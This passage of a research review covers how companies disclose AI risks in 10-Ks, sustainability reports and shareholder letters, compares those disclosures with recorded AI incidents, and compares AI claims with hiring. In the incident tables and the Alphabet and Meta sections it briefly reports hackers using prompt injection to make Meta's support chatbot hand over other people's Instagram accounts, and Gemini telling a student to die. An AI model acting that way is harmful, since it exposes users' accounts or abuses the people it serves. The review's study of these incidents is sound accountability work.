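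| Source | Documents | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 10-Ks of all US public companies for 2024 | Companies with an AI keyword in Risk Factors | 43% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK annual reports published in 2025 | Reports in which a language model found a risk attributed to AI | 41.2% |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 10-Ks available by August 15, 2025 | Companies that disclosed AI as a material risk | 72% |
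| Greaves | The two latest S&P 500 10-Ks as of May 1, 2025 | Companies that added or expanded AI warnings | 76% |

Company size probably explains most of the difference between 43% and 72%. The S&P 500 contains only large companies, while the full set of US filers includes many small companies and investment funds. The pattern is the same in the UK, where 68.6% of reports from FTSE 100 companies, the largest in London, contained an AI warning. The dates are closer than they look, because most companies publish their 10-K for 2024 in early 2025, so the same filings can appear as "2024" in one study and "2025" in another.

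The figures also depend on how AI warnings are defined. Greaves reports that 76% of companies expanded their AI warnings, while The Conference Board reports that 72% have them. The first share should not exceed the second, since a company that has expanded its warnings must have some, so the two sources presumably applied different rules.

The gaps are larger for particular risks. The Conference Board counted 41 companies that warned about evolving AI regulation, while Greaves counted 67 that warned about the EU's AI Act alone. The Conference Board found that 20% of companies described AI as a cybersecurity risk of any kind. Greaves found that 39% had added or expanded warnings about malicious use of AI, a category that also includes disinformation. A researcher testing whether cybersecurity warnings predict attacks could get different answers depending on whose coding they used.

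Greaves's comparison of wording from one year to the next may be the most useful part of the study. In its 10-K for 2023, Intel wrote that attackers "may leverage" AI to develop hacking tools, and a year later it changed this to "are leveraging". Salesforce made a similar change. eBay disclosed an unsuccessful attack that used AI to imitate a senior leader's voice. Investors learn more from a disclosure that specific than from another general warning about deepfakes. The changes at Intel and Salesforce are harder to interpret. They may reflect attacks the companies had seen, or only a lawyer's caution about calling a present danger hypothetical. They also concern what attackers do, so investors can learn little from them about how well either company defends itself.

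Companies' emphasis also depends on where they are. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) examined the annual reports of S&P Europe 350 companies and found that AI warnings had surged there too. European companies wrote more about the documentation, transparency and controls that new EU rules are likely to demand, while American companies emphasised reputation more. Sage (2025), in *Constructing Legitimacy Through AI Disclosure*, coded 2024 filings from 100 companies that mentioned AI, and found that those outside the US stressed ethics and regulation more. Companies in closely scrutinised industries also wrote more about AI and emphasised its risks. A German company that describes its AI controls at greater length than an American one may therefore only be responding to stricter rules.

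### Sustainability and responsible-AI reports

In a sustainability report, a company describes its effects on people and the environment and what it is doing about them. Some technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, also publish separate responsible-AI reports covering their principles and how they review and test new systems. These documents contain far more commitments than a typical list of risk factors, so they ought to be a better source of information about safety practice.

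The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires the companies it covers to have an outside firm check their sustainability reports. This check is less thorough than a financial audit, and the firm normally concludes only that it found no sign of serious errors. A company that publishes a voluntary responsible-AI report decides what to include and whether to have anyone outside check it.

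European companies must report on the topics they judge material. Nahrstedt (2026), in *Double Materiality in Practice*, read the sustainability reports of 241 large listed companies and recorded which of the ten topics in the 2023 standards each company considered material. Five topics are about the environment, four are about groups of people, such as workers and consumers, and one is about business conduct. None is about AI, so a company would probably have to report a harmful chatbot under "consumers and end-users" and a biased hiring system under "own workforce".

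Nearly every company judged its workforce a material topic for 2024. About 71% judged consumers and end-users material, including 15 of the 23 information technology companies. The other eight did not have to report on consumers. Some of them may sell only to other businesses, but those businesses can still use the software to make decisions about the public.

A company can add a topic of its own. *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the revised standards, allows companies that do so to borrow from other reporting frameworks. Companies therefore largely decide for themselves whether to report on AI and which measures to use. EFRAG drafts the standards for the European Commission, which adopted the revised version in July 2026. Comparisons will also be harder for a while, because companies reporting on 2026 can use the old version, the new one, or the old one with some of the new exemptions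 (EY, 2026). Nahrstedt notes that the EU has exempted about 80% of the companies that the directive used to cover.

The European rules separate exposure from safety practice more clearly than a 10-K does. A company has to judge whether a harm is material before considering its safeguards, and then describe the safeguards separately. A company with a dangerous product and excellent controls should therefore report the danger as material. If companies followed this rule, the list of material topics would show their exposure, and the description of safeguards would contain any evidence of care. Nahrstedt warns that some companies may instead have recorded their safeguards as positive effects.

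So far, companies have written little about AI in these reports. Bonsón and Bednárová (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures in Sustainability Reports*, observed that no disclosure standard yet reflected concerns about transparency in the use of AI. Bonsón, Bednárová and Perea (2023), in *Disclosures about algorithmic decision making*, searched 962 annual and sustainability reports that 337 Western European companies published in 2018 and 2019. They found that disclosure was at an early stage and that financial companies were among the first to provide it.

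Newer reports mention AI more often, but not in much greater depth. *Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026) examined 20 reports from industries that rely heavily on digital technology. It found little about how companies govern AI internally or how automated decisions affect people's rights. One reason may be that companies have little to describe. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a survey of companies in 11 sectors, found that many were experimenting with AI faster than they were establishing who was accountable for it.

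None of these studies compared sustainability or responsible-AI reports with later incidents or with what companies did to make their systems safe, so they provide no evidence that a company with a fuller responsible-AI report is more careful. Some research on sustainability in general gives reason to doubt that it is. *Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* cites a finding that companies that adopt double materiality do not necessarily change how they manage environmental, social and governance risks. Possible explanations are that the reporting was symbolic, that the companies already managed these risks well, or that it was too early to see a change.

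### Shareholder letters and demands for more reporting

Chief executives use their annual letters mainly to explain strategy, so AI tends to appear in them as an opportunity. In April 2024 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders that AI might prove as important as the printing press or the steam engine. He also warned that criminals were using AI to break into companies' systems and wrote that the bank was using AI to stop them, but shareholders cannot tell from this how well the defences work.

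Outside checks on such letters are weak. In the UK, auditors must confirm that the strategic report, the part of the annual report that covers the main risks, is consistent with the accounts. They can do this without finding out whether the company tests its chatbots. A founders' letter in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's, is an exception because prospectuses carry stricter liability.

Researchers have paid less attention to shareholder letters than to risk factors. The American counts come from 10-Ks, which normally do not include the letter. UK annual reports usually include one, but Jaworski and Sutton did not report results for letters separately or compare any part of the reports with later conduct.

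Some shareholders have asked companies to disclose more about AI. US shareholders who meet certain conditions can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, although the result is usually not binding. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025) covers proposals about board oversight, child safety, misinformation, weapons and data centres' energy use. Many asked the company to publish its policies and practices. Hong also notes a concern that voluntary statements of principle may be no more than "marketing window dressing".

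Most of these proposals go to a few technology companies, and support for them has fallen. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The highest vote in 2026 was 18.4%, for a proposal that Amazon report on how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets. A proposal that Alphabet make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI won 3.7%.

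These totals understate outside investors' interest, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes. One proposal asked both companies to assess the risks of improperly using other people's data in AI. It won 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet, where the founders control 52.9% of the votes, and 10.2% at Meta, where the figure is 60.8%. If the founders voted against it, at least 26% of the other votes at each company supported it.

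Shareholders are also submitting fewer proposals. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports about 789 on all subjects in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. The SEC's staff had largely stopped ruling on whether companies could exclude proposals. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12, and the staff agreed that it could exclude five. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven without a ruling, and Glass Lewis found that none of them reached a vote.

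The votes show that a minority of investors want more information than companies now provide. The other investors are not necessarily satisfied, since some might vote against a new AI report because it would probably be as vague as the existing ones. Even if a proposal passed, the company would usually produce another report about itself.

### Measuring words and measuring conduct

Suppose two lenders both write that, because their AI model can be unreliable, a person reviews every credit decision above £50,000. One lender's reviewers reopen each file and overturn a tenth of the decisions, while the other's approve each decision within seconds. Both statements are true, and a coder following Jaworski and Sutton's rules would rate both as substantive. A third lender might have the strictest reviews and not mention them, because its lawyers saw no benefit in disclosing them.

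Every figure in a content analysis comes from the text, so better coding cannot show whether a company's statements are true. High agreement between coders shows only that they understood a sentence in the same way. Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge that a company with detailed disclosure may simply face more scrutiny or have a more sophisticated investor-relations team. A company that discloses little may have missed the risk, may have chosen not to mention it, or may have no material AI risk to report.

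Companies can now also use generative AI to write their reports. If a language model can produce a plausible paragraph about controls in seconds, detail will become a weaker sign that anyone at the company has thought about those controls. To tell the two lenders apart, an investor would need evidence from outside the annual report, such as a log of how often each lender's reviewers overruled its model.

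## AI incidents compared with the risks companies had disclosed

Public records of AI incidents come mostly from journalists and researchers, so they provide a largely independent check on what companies tell investors. Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used them to check whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that later occurred, and found a warning in just under half of cases. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, also used such records and found that companies almost never told investors about an incident after it happened. Neither team tested whether companies that warn investors have more or fewer incidents than those that don't.

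### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues began with 9,001 incidents and identified the companies that had provided or deployed the AI system in each. Companies registered with the SEC were involved in 2,230 of the incidents. They then collected 18,229 filings by the 328 SEC-registered companies involved, including annual reports, quarterly reports and 8-Ks.

The comparison used the same 24 risk types for both incidents and filings. These come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 published descriptions of AI risks. One type is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Another is lack of capability or robustness, which covers a car that crashes or an agent that deletes the wrong files. Each incident has one type, but a filing can include warnings about several.

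The researchers searched the Risk Factors sections for warnings by extracting each sentence that mentioned AI, along with the sentences next to it. Of the 7,495 passages, 2,367 named a harm that AI could cause. The rest were about business matters such as competition and cost, which fits the earlier finding that many "AI risks" in 10-Ks have little to do with safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the labelling. Its labels agreed closely with a person's on 100 incidents (kappa 0.92) and 100 passages (kappa 0.89).

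For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had already named the risk type in its filings when the incident began. They then checked whether the company named it in its next annual or quarterly report, or reported the incident itself. They could make both checks for 1,901 incidents. When an incident involved several companies, a warning from any one of them counted.

| Outcome | Named before | Named after | Incidents | Example |
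|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Hackers trick Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them other people's Instagram accounts |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snap's chatbot posts an unintelligible image to Snapchat's Stories |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems keep collecting data from users under 18 |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctures a can of bear spray, and 24 workers go to hospital |

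### Two Alphabet incidents

In its 10-K of January 31, 2024, Alphabet warned that its AI efforts might create risks related to "harmful content", inaccuracies, discrimination, defamation and several other problems. That November, a student asked Gemini for help with a question about ageing adults, and the chatbot called him a burden on society and told him to die. The incident's risk type is exposure to toxic content, so the words "harmful content" are enough to count it as disclosed. In its next 10-K, Alphabet repeated the list and added "violation of rights of publicity", which was unrelated to the incident. An investor who read the first 10-K would have known that Alphabet's AI could produce harmful content, but not how often it did so or how well Google's filters worked.

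The missed incident dates from March 2020. Researchers ran 19.8 hours of recorded speech through speech recognition systems from Google, Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The 10-Ks of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and IBM at the time named no AI harm. Microsoft had warned that its datasets might "contain biased information", but the repository separates biased decisions from lower accuracy for some groups. The speech incident belongs to the second type, so it counts as missed for all five companies.

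By contrast, a 2018 incident counted as covered. A researcher found that Microsoft's face analysis software interpreted Black basketball players' expressions as more negative than white players'. The repository classifies this as discrimination, so the same sentence about biased information covered it. Few investors would have thought Microsoft's warning applied to faces but not to voices, so some incidents labeled as missed are closer to covered than that label implies.

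The Turkish news outlets' loss of search traffic is a clearer example of an undisclosed risk, because Alphabet did not warn about that kind of harm in its 10-K before the incident or in the one after it.

### Which harms companies had warned about

Companies were far more likely to name the risk type behind a system failure than behind a social system harm. For system failures, in which an AI system malfunctions, gives false information or is vulnerable to attack, they named the risk type in 67% of cases, either before the incident or in the next report. For social system harms, which damage the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power, the figure was 2%. If only warnings before the incident count, the figures are 62% and 1%.

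Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is financial, since someone whose car crashes can sue the manufacturer, but harm to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. Companies had disclosed the risk type of 383 incidents involving AI safety, failures or limitations. For 245 of these, they described the harm only as harm to themselves.

Some of the results fit this explanation less well. Amazon had named the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, although the incidents included injuries to workers and products that failed their users. The researchers think the companies' size may have made these incidents immaterial. But Alphabet is just as large, and it had named the relevant risk type before 44% of its incidents. AI may be more central to Alphabet's business, or its lawyers may prefer longer lists of risks. The researchers could not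 observe what the incidents cost, so they cannot tell whether companies omitted harms because those harms cost them little.

Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, and Meta before 41%. This gap doesn't show that Tesla is more candid or more careful, because most of its incidents involve driver assistance, and it has warned investors about failures of that technology since February 2016. In its February 2021 10-K, Tesla said that its cars had been in accidents causing death or injury and that it expected more. Meta's incidents include fraud, privacy violations, discrimination and hacking, so it would have needed many more warnings to match Tesla's figure.

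Companies were also more likely to have warned about systems they built than about systems they only deployed. They had named the risk type before 58% of incidents in which they only provided the system and 24% of those in which they only deployed it. An investor in a bank or retailer that buys its AI from a supplier is therefore less likely to find a relevant warning than an investor in the supplier.

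### How much of the match is luck

If a company warns investors about every AI risk, any later incident will match one of its warnings. The researchers ran a shuffling test to find out how much this matters.

Suppose a company has six system failures and four social harms in one year, and its 10-K warns only about system failures. It has then warned about all of the system failures and none of the social harms. If the ten incidents' risk labels were shuffled and reassigned at random, six would still be risks the company had warned about, so on average 60% of the incidents in each original group would match a warning. If the real match rates are far from the shuffled ones, the company's warnings depend on the kind of harm.

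Allmendinger and colleagues did this 1,000 times for the incidents of each company in each year.

| Share of incidents the company had warned about | Observed | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Social system harms | 1% | 29% |

For social harms, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it remains when the comparison is made within companies. Alphabet had warned about 66% of its system failures and Microsoft about 60%, but neither had warned about any of its social harms.

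For system failures, the gap is only eight percentage points. Most of the 62% therefore reflects how many risks companies listed and which companies had incidents, rather than a close fit between a company's warnings and its failures. The test may understate the fit, though, because shuffling changes nothing when all of a company's incidents in a year have the same risk type, which is nearly the case for Tesla.

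The results also depend on how finely the researchers divide the risks. They repeated the match twice, once using the repository's seven broad domains and once counting a warning about any AI harm as a match.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
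| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With seven domains, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. That is too generous, so the researchers have good reason to prefer 24 types. Still, the fall from 98% to 58% means that the near-total absence of social harms partly depends on how harms are categorized. The bottom row, which is the hardest to dispute, shows that in a quarter of incidents the companies involved had not named any AI harm, before or after.

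A warning can match an incident's risk type without describing the same harm or the same kind of AI system. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, 89 had a warning that described the right kind of harm, but only 46 of those warnings were about the same kind of AI system. The other 43 were about the company's AI in general or about another system. Tesla accounted for 26 of the 46 specific warnings, while only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents in the sample had one. If the sample is typical, companies had given a specific warning before about 22% of all the matched incidents, half the headline figure. Two Claude models labelled the sample, and they may make some of the same mistakes.

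### What companies tell investors afterwards

Companies rarely change their warnings because of an incident. After 45% of the covered incidents, the relevant passage stayed the same, and after another 44%, the company changed the wording without adding anything about that kind of risk. Of all 1,901 matched incidents, only 23 (1%) led a company to revise a warning to name the technology, product or harm involved. For example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in July 2022 after a fatal crash.

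Meta's response to the Instagram hack was more typical. In January 2026, Meta had warned that its AI initiatives "may introduce" new vulnerabilities, including prompt injection. Hackers began exploiting the support chatbot on April 17. In its quarterly report of April 30, Meta wrote that its AI initiatives "have introduced" such vulnerabilities, but did not mention the hack. The researchers classed the revision as unspecific. An investor who read both reports closely might have noticed the change of tense, but could not have learned about the hack from it.

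Chincholikar and Chawla examined whether companies disclose AI incidents to investors. They took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 US companies. They then searched each company's 10-Ks, 10-Qs (quarterly reports) and 8-Ks for the 12 months after the incident. In 278 cases they found only general language about the same technology or kind of harm, and in 22 they found nothing related. Companies identified the incident itself in four cases (1.3%) and a resulting lawsuit or investigation in three more.

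The seven exceptions mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge at Cruise, its driverless car subsidiary. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content led to a specific disclosure, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

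Chincholikar and Chawla found some disclosure in filings for 4.8% of severe incidents and 1.9% of limited ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only seven disclosed incidents, the study could have reliably detected a difference only if the rate for severe incidents had been about 13% or higher. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no known disclosure and found none that their searches had missed.

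Their figures differ greatly from those of Allmendinger and colleagues, mainly because the two teams used different tests. The table lists the tests in order of strictness, but the incidents and companies differ between studies.

| What the company must have written | Incidents that pass | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Something about the same technology or the same kind of harm, within a year after | 93% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
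| A warning about any AI harm, before or after | 74% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| A warning about the same risk type, before or after | 50% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| Something about both the technology and the kind of harm, within a year after | 30% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| A warning beforehand about the same harm from the same kind of system | about 22% | Estimated from Allmendinger and colleagues' sample |
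| A report of the incident itself | 1–2% | Both |

A company's lawyers and its critics could cite different rows, the first as evidence that the company told investors about the risk and the last as evidence that it told them nothing. The lower rows are more useful for judging safety practice, because a company can pass the tests in the upper rows with a general paragraph about AI.

Neither team claims that companies broke the law, and some were only indirectly involved in the incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search earnings calls or press releases, where a company might have discussed an incident more openly.

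### Why fewer incidents now go without a warning

The share of incidents involving risks that companies had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at anticipating harm. More of them may also now warn about AI regardless of their own risks, so that more incidents match a warning.

The second explanation has more support. Companies began warning at about the same time, and their own incidents seem to have had little to do with it. The share of companies in the sample that named any AI harm in their risk factors rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company named a risk type for the first time. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and more than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% followed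 an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year.

The number of missed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter. The share of incidents that were missed fell because the number of disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. Many of these were system failures at Alphabet, which accounted for 165 of the 307 disclosed system failures in 2024–26. Since few of Alphabet's warnings in the sample were specific, a handful of general sentences in its filings may explain much of the apparent improvement.

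But warnings have not spread to every kind of harm. No more than 2% of the companies warn about any of the three social system harms, and even after 2023, companies had not disclosed the relevant risk before 96% of these incidents. Over the same period, the equivalent share for incidents involving discrimination or toxic content aimed at groups fell from 85% to 3%. Investors can still learn something from which harms companies name, but they learn more about what the industry's lawyers consider risky than about any one company.

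### Warned-about incidents and companies that warn

Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often companies that had an AI incident had warned of the risk beforehand. An investor reading a warning needs to know how likely a company that warns is to have an incident. We can infer little about that likelihood from the study's measure unless we also know how often companies without incidents warn.

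As a simplified example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies will have an incident and that 45 of those 100 have warned about it, which is close to the real figure of 44.8% for incidents. The table shows what a warning would mean, depending on how many of the other 900 companies also warned.

| Incident-free companies that warned | Chance of an incident after a warning | Chance of an incident without one |
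|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 6% |
| 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 7% | 17% |

In the first row, companies that warned of a risk are more likely to have an incident than companies that did not. In the second row they are equally likely to have one, and in the third they are less likely. The published results are compatible with all three rows because the researchers selected all 328 companies for having been involved in an incident, which leaves no incident-free companies to fill in the first column.

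About 3,000 US public companies (43%) mentioned AI among their risks in their annual reports for 2024. Even if these included all 328 companies in the sample, a rough estimate is that nine in ten of the companies that warned about AI would have had no recorded incident in more than ten years. So a warning cannot be strong evidence that a company will have an incident recorded in the databases.

Companies with AI incidents probably warn about AI more than the average company does, but the available figures are hard to compare. At the end of 2024, 46% of the companies with incidents in the sample named an AI harm in their current filings, while 43% of all US companies mentioned AI risk. The 43% comes from a looser keyword test, so the share of all companies that named an actual harm would be lower. Companies with incidents are also larger than average, and large companies warn more anyway.

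*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared 480 incidents with rules in the EU's AI Act and two other frameworks. Compliance with the AI Act was 17 times higher when the company had detected the incident itself. Internal monitoring might make companies more careful, or companies that already follow the rules might be more likely to monitor their systems. The study could not include failures that good monitoring had prevented.

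### How incidents reach the databases

Chincholikar and Chawla say an AI failure enters their sample only if someone publicises it, the record names an organisation, and they can link that organisation to a listed company. The last two conditions excluded 1,082 of their 1,389 incidents, including 398 whose records named only individuals or general groups such as scammers, and 243 that involved private companies.

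The filters change the mix of harms as well as the number of incidents. Malicious use accounts for 43% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected but only 8% of those they could match to filings. These incidents often dropped out because nobody could identify the company behind the AI system. The share of system failures and related safety problems rises from 13% to 30%. The finding that companies had warned of half of their incidents therefore leaves out most cases of fraud and disinformation.

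Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, partly because they attract more press attention. A chatbot that insults a customer, for example, is more likely to make the news if Google made it than if a regional insurer did. Large companies also write longer risk-factor sections, so size alone could make companies with more warnings appear to have more incidents.

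Openness can have a similar effect. Outside researchers uncovered both the speech and face analysis incidents by testing products that anyone could use. A company that refused such access would have been harder to test and might have had fewer recorded incidents.

Trends in incident counts also depend on how the databases collect incidents. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the AI Incident Database at 1,140 incidents in 2025, while the OECD's largely automated tracker was adding about 330 reports a month. The OECD tracker supplied about two thirds of the 9,001 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counted 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. But Atherton cautions that not all new entries describe recent events,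 so the increase may partly reflect how quickly editors worked through older cases.

Official reporting could remove some of these biases. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a US national database where companies could report AI incidents. The article compares the proposal with federal tracking of aviation incidents. But if reporting were voluntary, the most conscientious companies might again appear to have the worst records, because they would report more of their incidents.

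### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have tested whether companies that disclose more AI risks, or make more commitments about AI safety, later have more or fewer AI incidents. Researchers have studied related questions, including whether share prices fall less after an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

*AI Disclosure and Corporate Misconduct Panel (U.S., 2020–2024)* (Bonelli, 2026) comes closest to making this comparison. It covers about 50 to 60 large US companies and relates the number of AI-related words in each 10-K to the number of regulatory enforcement actions against the company that year. It includes companies that had no enforcement actions, which gives it a comparison group that the incident studies lack. But the word list includes "predict", "forecast" and "analytics", so a company could score highly without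 discussing AI risk at all. The enforcement actions also need not involve AI. A link between word counts and penalties for false accounts, for example, would not show how companies test their AI systems.

Economists have written down the relationship that such a study would need to test. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, give the probability of a harmful event as:

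p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the risk without AI, z is how heavily the company uses AI, s is how well it manages social risks, and η sets how strongly AI use raises the risk. Both z and s run from 0 to 1. With invented values of 1% for p₀ and 10% for η, a company with the heaviest possible AI use (z = 1) would have a 3.5% chance of a harmful event if s were 0.5, and a 1.1% chance if s were 0.9. A company that used no AI would have a 1% chance whatever its s. The formula separates exposure (z) from safety practice (s), but Ceccarelli and Wang assume it rather than estimate it, and they test its implications with market prices, not incident counts.

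There is even less evidence on commitments. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) looked for published responsible AI principles at more than 8,700 companies and found 125 sets. Because so few companies had principles, investors could in theory have learned a good deal from which ones did. But the principles were highly similar, and companies were more likely to publish them when they were trying to hire AI scientists, who tend to favour them. The study did not examine whether companies with principles went on to cause less harm. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their promises, but relied on what the companies had publicly disclosed.

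Allmendinger and colleagues have published their labelled incidents and filing passages as the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus, along with the instructions they gave the models. For a better study, another team could apply the same instructions to similar companies with no recorded incidents. Carmakers would be a sensible place to start, because researchers could account for differences in exposure by comparing crash rates per mile driven while driver assistance is on.

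## AI claims compared with hiring, patents and market prices

AI incidents are rare and the databases miss many of them, so some economists have compared companies' claims with things that are easier to count. A company that tells investors it is building AI systems, for example, should employ people who can build them. Most of this research is about AI washing, in which companies exaggerate or invent their use of AI or their investment in it. AI washing has led to SEC charges and, according to Fortune (2026), to many of the 51 AI-related class actions that investors filed in five years. The research can show whether companies are honest about how much AI they build, but it doesn't measure how carefully they build it.

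### Earnings calls and employees' résumés

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what US executives told analysts with the make-up of their workforces from 2016 to mid-2024. The study uses only the prepared remarks at the start of each earnings call, because executives choose those words in advance. For each year, an algorithm found the 100 terms that executives used in contexts most like those of "AI". ChatGPT then read the passages containing these terms. Li kept only those in which the company was currently investing in AI, was doing the work itself and needed staff with AI skills. The score for "AI talk" is:

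AI talk = 100 × sum over all terms of (similarity to "AI" × number of uses) / total words

Suppose a 4,000-word presentation uses a term with a similarity of 0.8 five times and one with a similarity of 0.5 twice. Its score is 100 × (4 + 1) / 4,000 = 0.125, about 14 times the average. The average is low because at least three quarters of the scores are zero.

To measure action, or "AI walk", Li took résumé data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and counted the jobs whose descriptions include at least one of that year's AI terms:

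AI walk = 100 × AI-related jobs this quarter / all jobs with descriptions last quarter

A company with 30 AI-related jobs out of 6,000 would score 0.5, slightly above the average of 0.39. Employees write their own résumés and may exaggerate too, but the measure seems to reflect real work. When a company's AI walk was one standard deviation (about 1.2 percentage points) higher, it filed roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter, whereas it filed about 3% fewer when its AI talk was one standard deviation higher.

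Li left out companies that never mentioned AI, companies with fewer than 100 employees in the data, and the information and technology industries, where AI is often the product. That left 721 companies and 20,135 quarterly observations.

Talk about AI over the previous eight quarters predicted a company's current share of AI staff when Li compared companies with one another. One standard deviation more talk in an earlier quarter went with about 4 to 14 more AI staff per 10,000 jobs, even after controls for sales, age and research spending. But the relationship disappeared when Li compared each company with its own average (firm fixed effects). Those estimates are consistent with at most about two extra AI staff per 10,000 jobs for talk in any one quarter.

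Both results can be true, as in a hypothetical comparison between a bank that has always had a large AI team and a mining company that has never had one. The bank talks about AI more, so an investor who listened to both companies' calls would guess correctly which had more AI staff. If the bank then doubled the time it spent talking about AI, the investor would be wrong to expect more hiring.

This doesn't prove that the bank exaggerated, since it might have started mentioning its existing team more often in response to analysts' interest. A 2026 poster by Li partly addresses this objection by counting plans for future AI work instead of current work, and it also finds no link within companies. A second difficulty is that a score that is usually zero and occasionally jumps is a noisy measure of what a company tells investors. Such noise pushes estimates towards zero, especially when a company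 is compared with itself.

The noise can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found a link in earlier data. Before 2019, companies that talked more about AI than usual went on to employ more AI staff, but after 2019 they did not. Li attributes the change to a growing gap between claims and investment.

### Annual reports and AI staff

Cao, Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, which uses US 10-Ks for 2010 to 2023. They searched the Business section and management's discussion of results for AI terms, then used ChatGPT to check, from about 800 words around each term, that the company was describing AI and to classify its use.

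Companies with a larger share of AI staff were more likely to describe their use of AI in the following year's report. Cao and colleagues estimate that one extra percentage point of AI staff raises the chance by 0.6 percentage points, but the coefficient in their results implies a larger increase, from the average of 9.4% to about 16%. One percentage point is a large difference, since AI staff made up only 0.1% of the average company's workforce.

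The link held for claims about raising revenue, such as using AI to develop products, but there was no clear link for claims about cutting costs. A company can cut costs with AI bought from a supplier, so it may need few specialists of its own. It may also be easier to exaggerate efficiency gains than to make up a product.

Cao and colleagues also found that companies that disclosed AI use had about 16% higher sales the next year than similar companies that did not. They interpret this as evidence that the disclosures help predict growth. But their test compares sales levels, and although it controls for total assets and other characteristics, it does not control for sales in the year of disclosure. The companies that disclosed AI use may therefore already have had higher sales.

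### Why the two studies disagree

One possible reason is legal liability. Lawyers review 10-Ks closely, while executives' forecasts on earnings calls are easily protected from legal claims, so we might expect 10-Ks to be more accurate. But when comparing companies with one another, Li also found a link between AI talk on earnings calls and AI staff, so liability is not needed to explain the favourable result.

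The type of comparison explains more of the difference in results. Cao and colleagues compared different companies in the same broad industry and year. If they had compared each company with itself over time, their result might have disappeared, as Li's did.

They also included technology companies. In 2023, 56% of companies in the information industry described using AI, compared with 20% of all companies. Many technology companies both employ AI specialists and have to explain their products to investors, which would strengthen the link between AI staffing and AI disclosure.

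The studies also differ in timing. Cao and colleagues tested whether a company's AI staff predicted what it wrote a year later, whereas Li tested whether what a company said predicted its later AI staff. A company that accurately described a team it already had would fit Cao's finding without contradicting Li's.

*Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) gives another reason not to assume that formal documents are more reliable. It measured how much companies said in annual reports or earnings calls about AI investments they had already made, and found no significant relationship with their share of AI-skilled employees.

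### Companies that understate their AI investment

Some companies do more than they disclose, perhaps to avoid helping competitors. Ju calls this "AI hushing" and measures it on the same scale as washing. Each year, Ju sorts a company and its peers into ten equal groups by how much they disclose about AI investment, and again by their share of AI-skilled staff:

Gap = disclosure group − staff group

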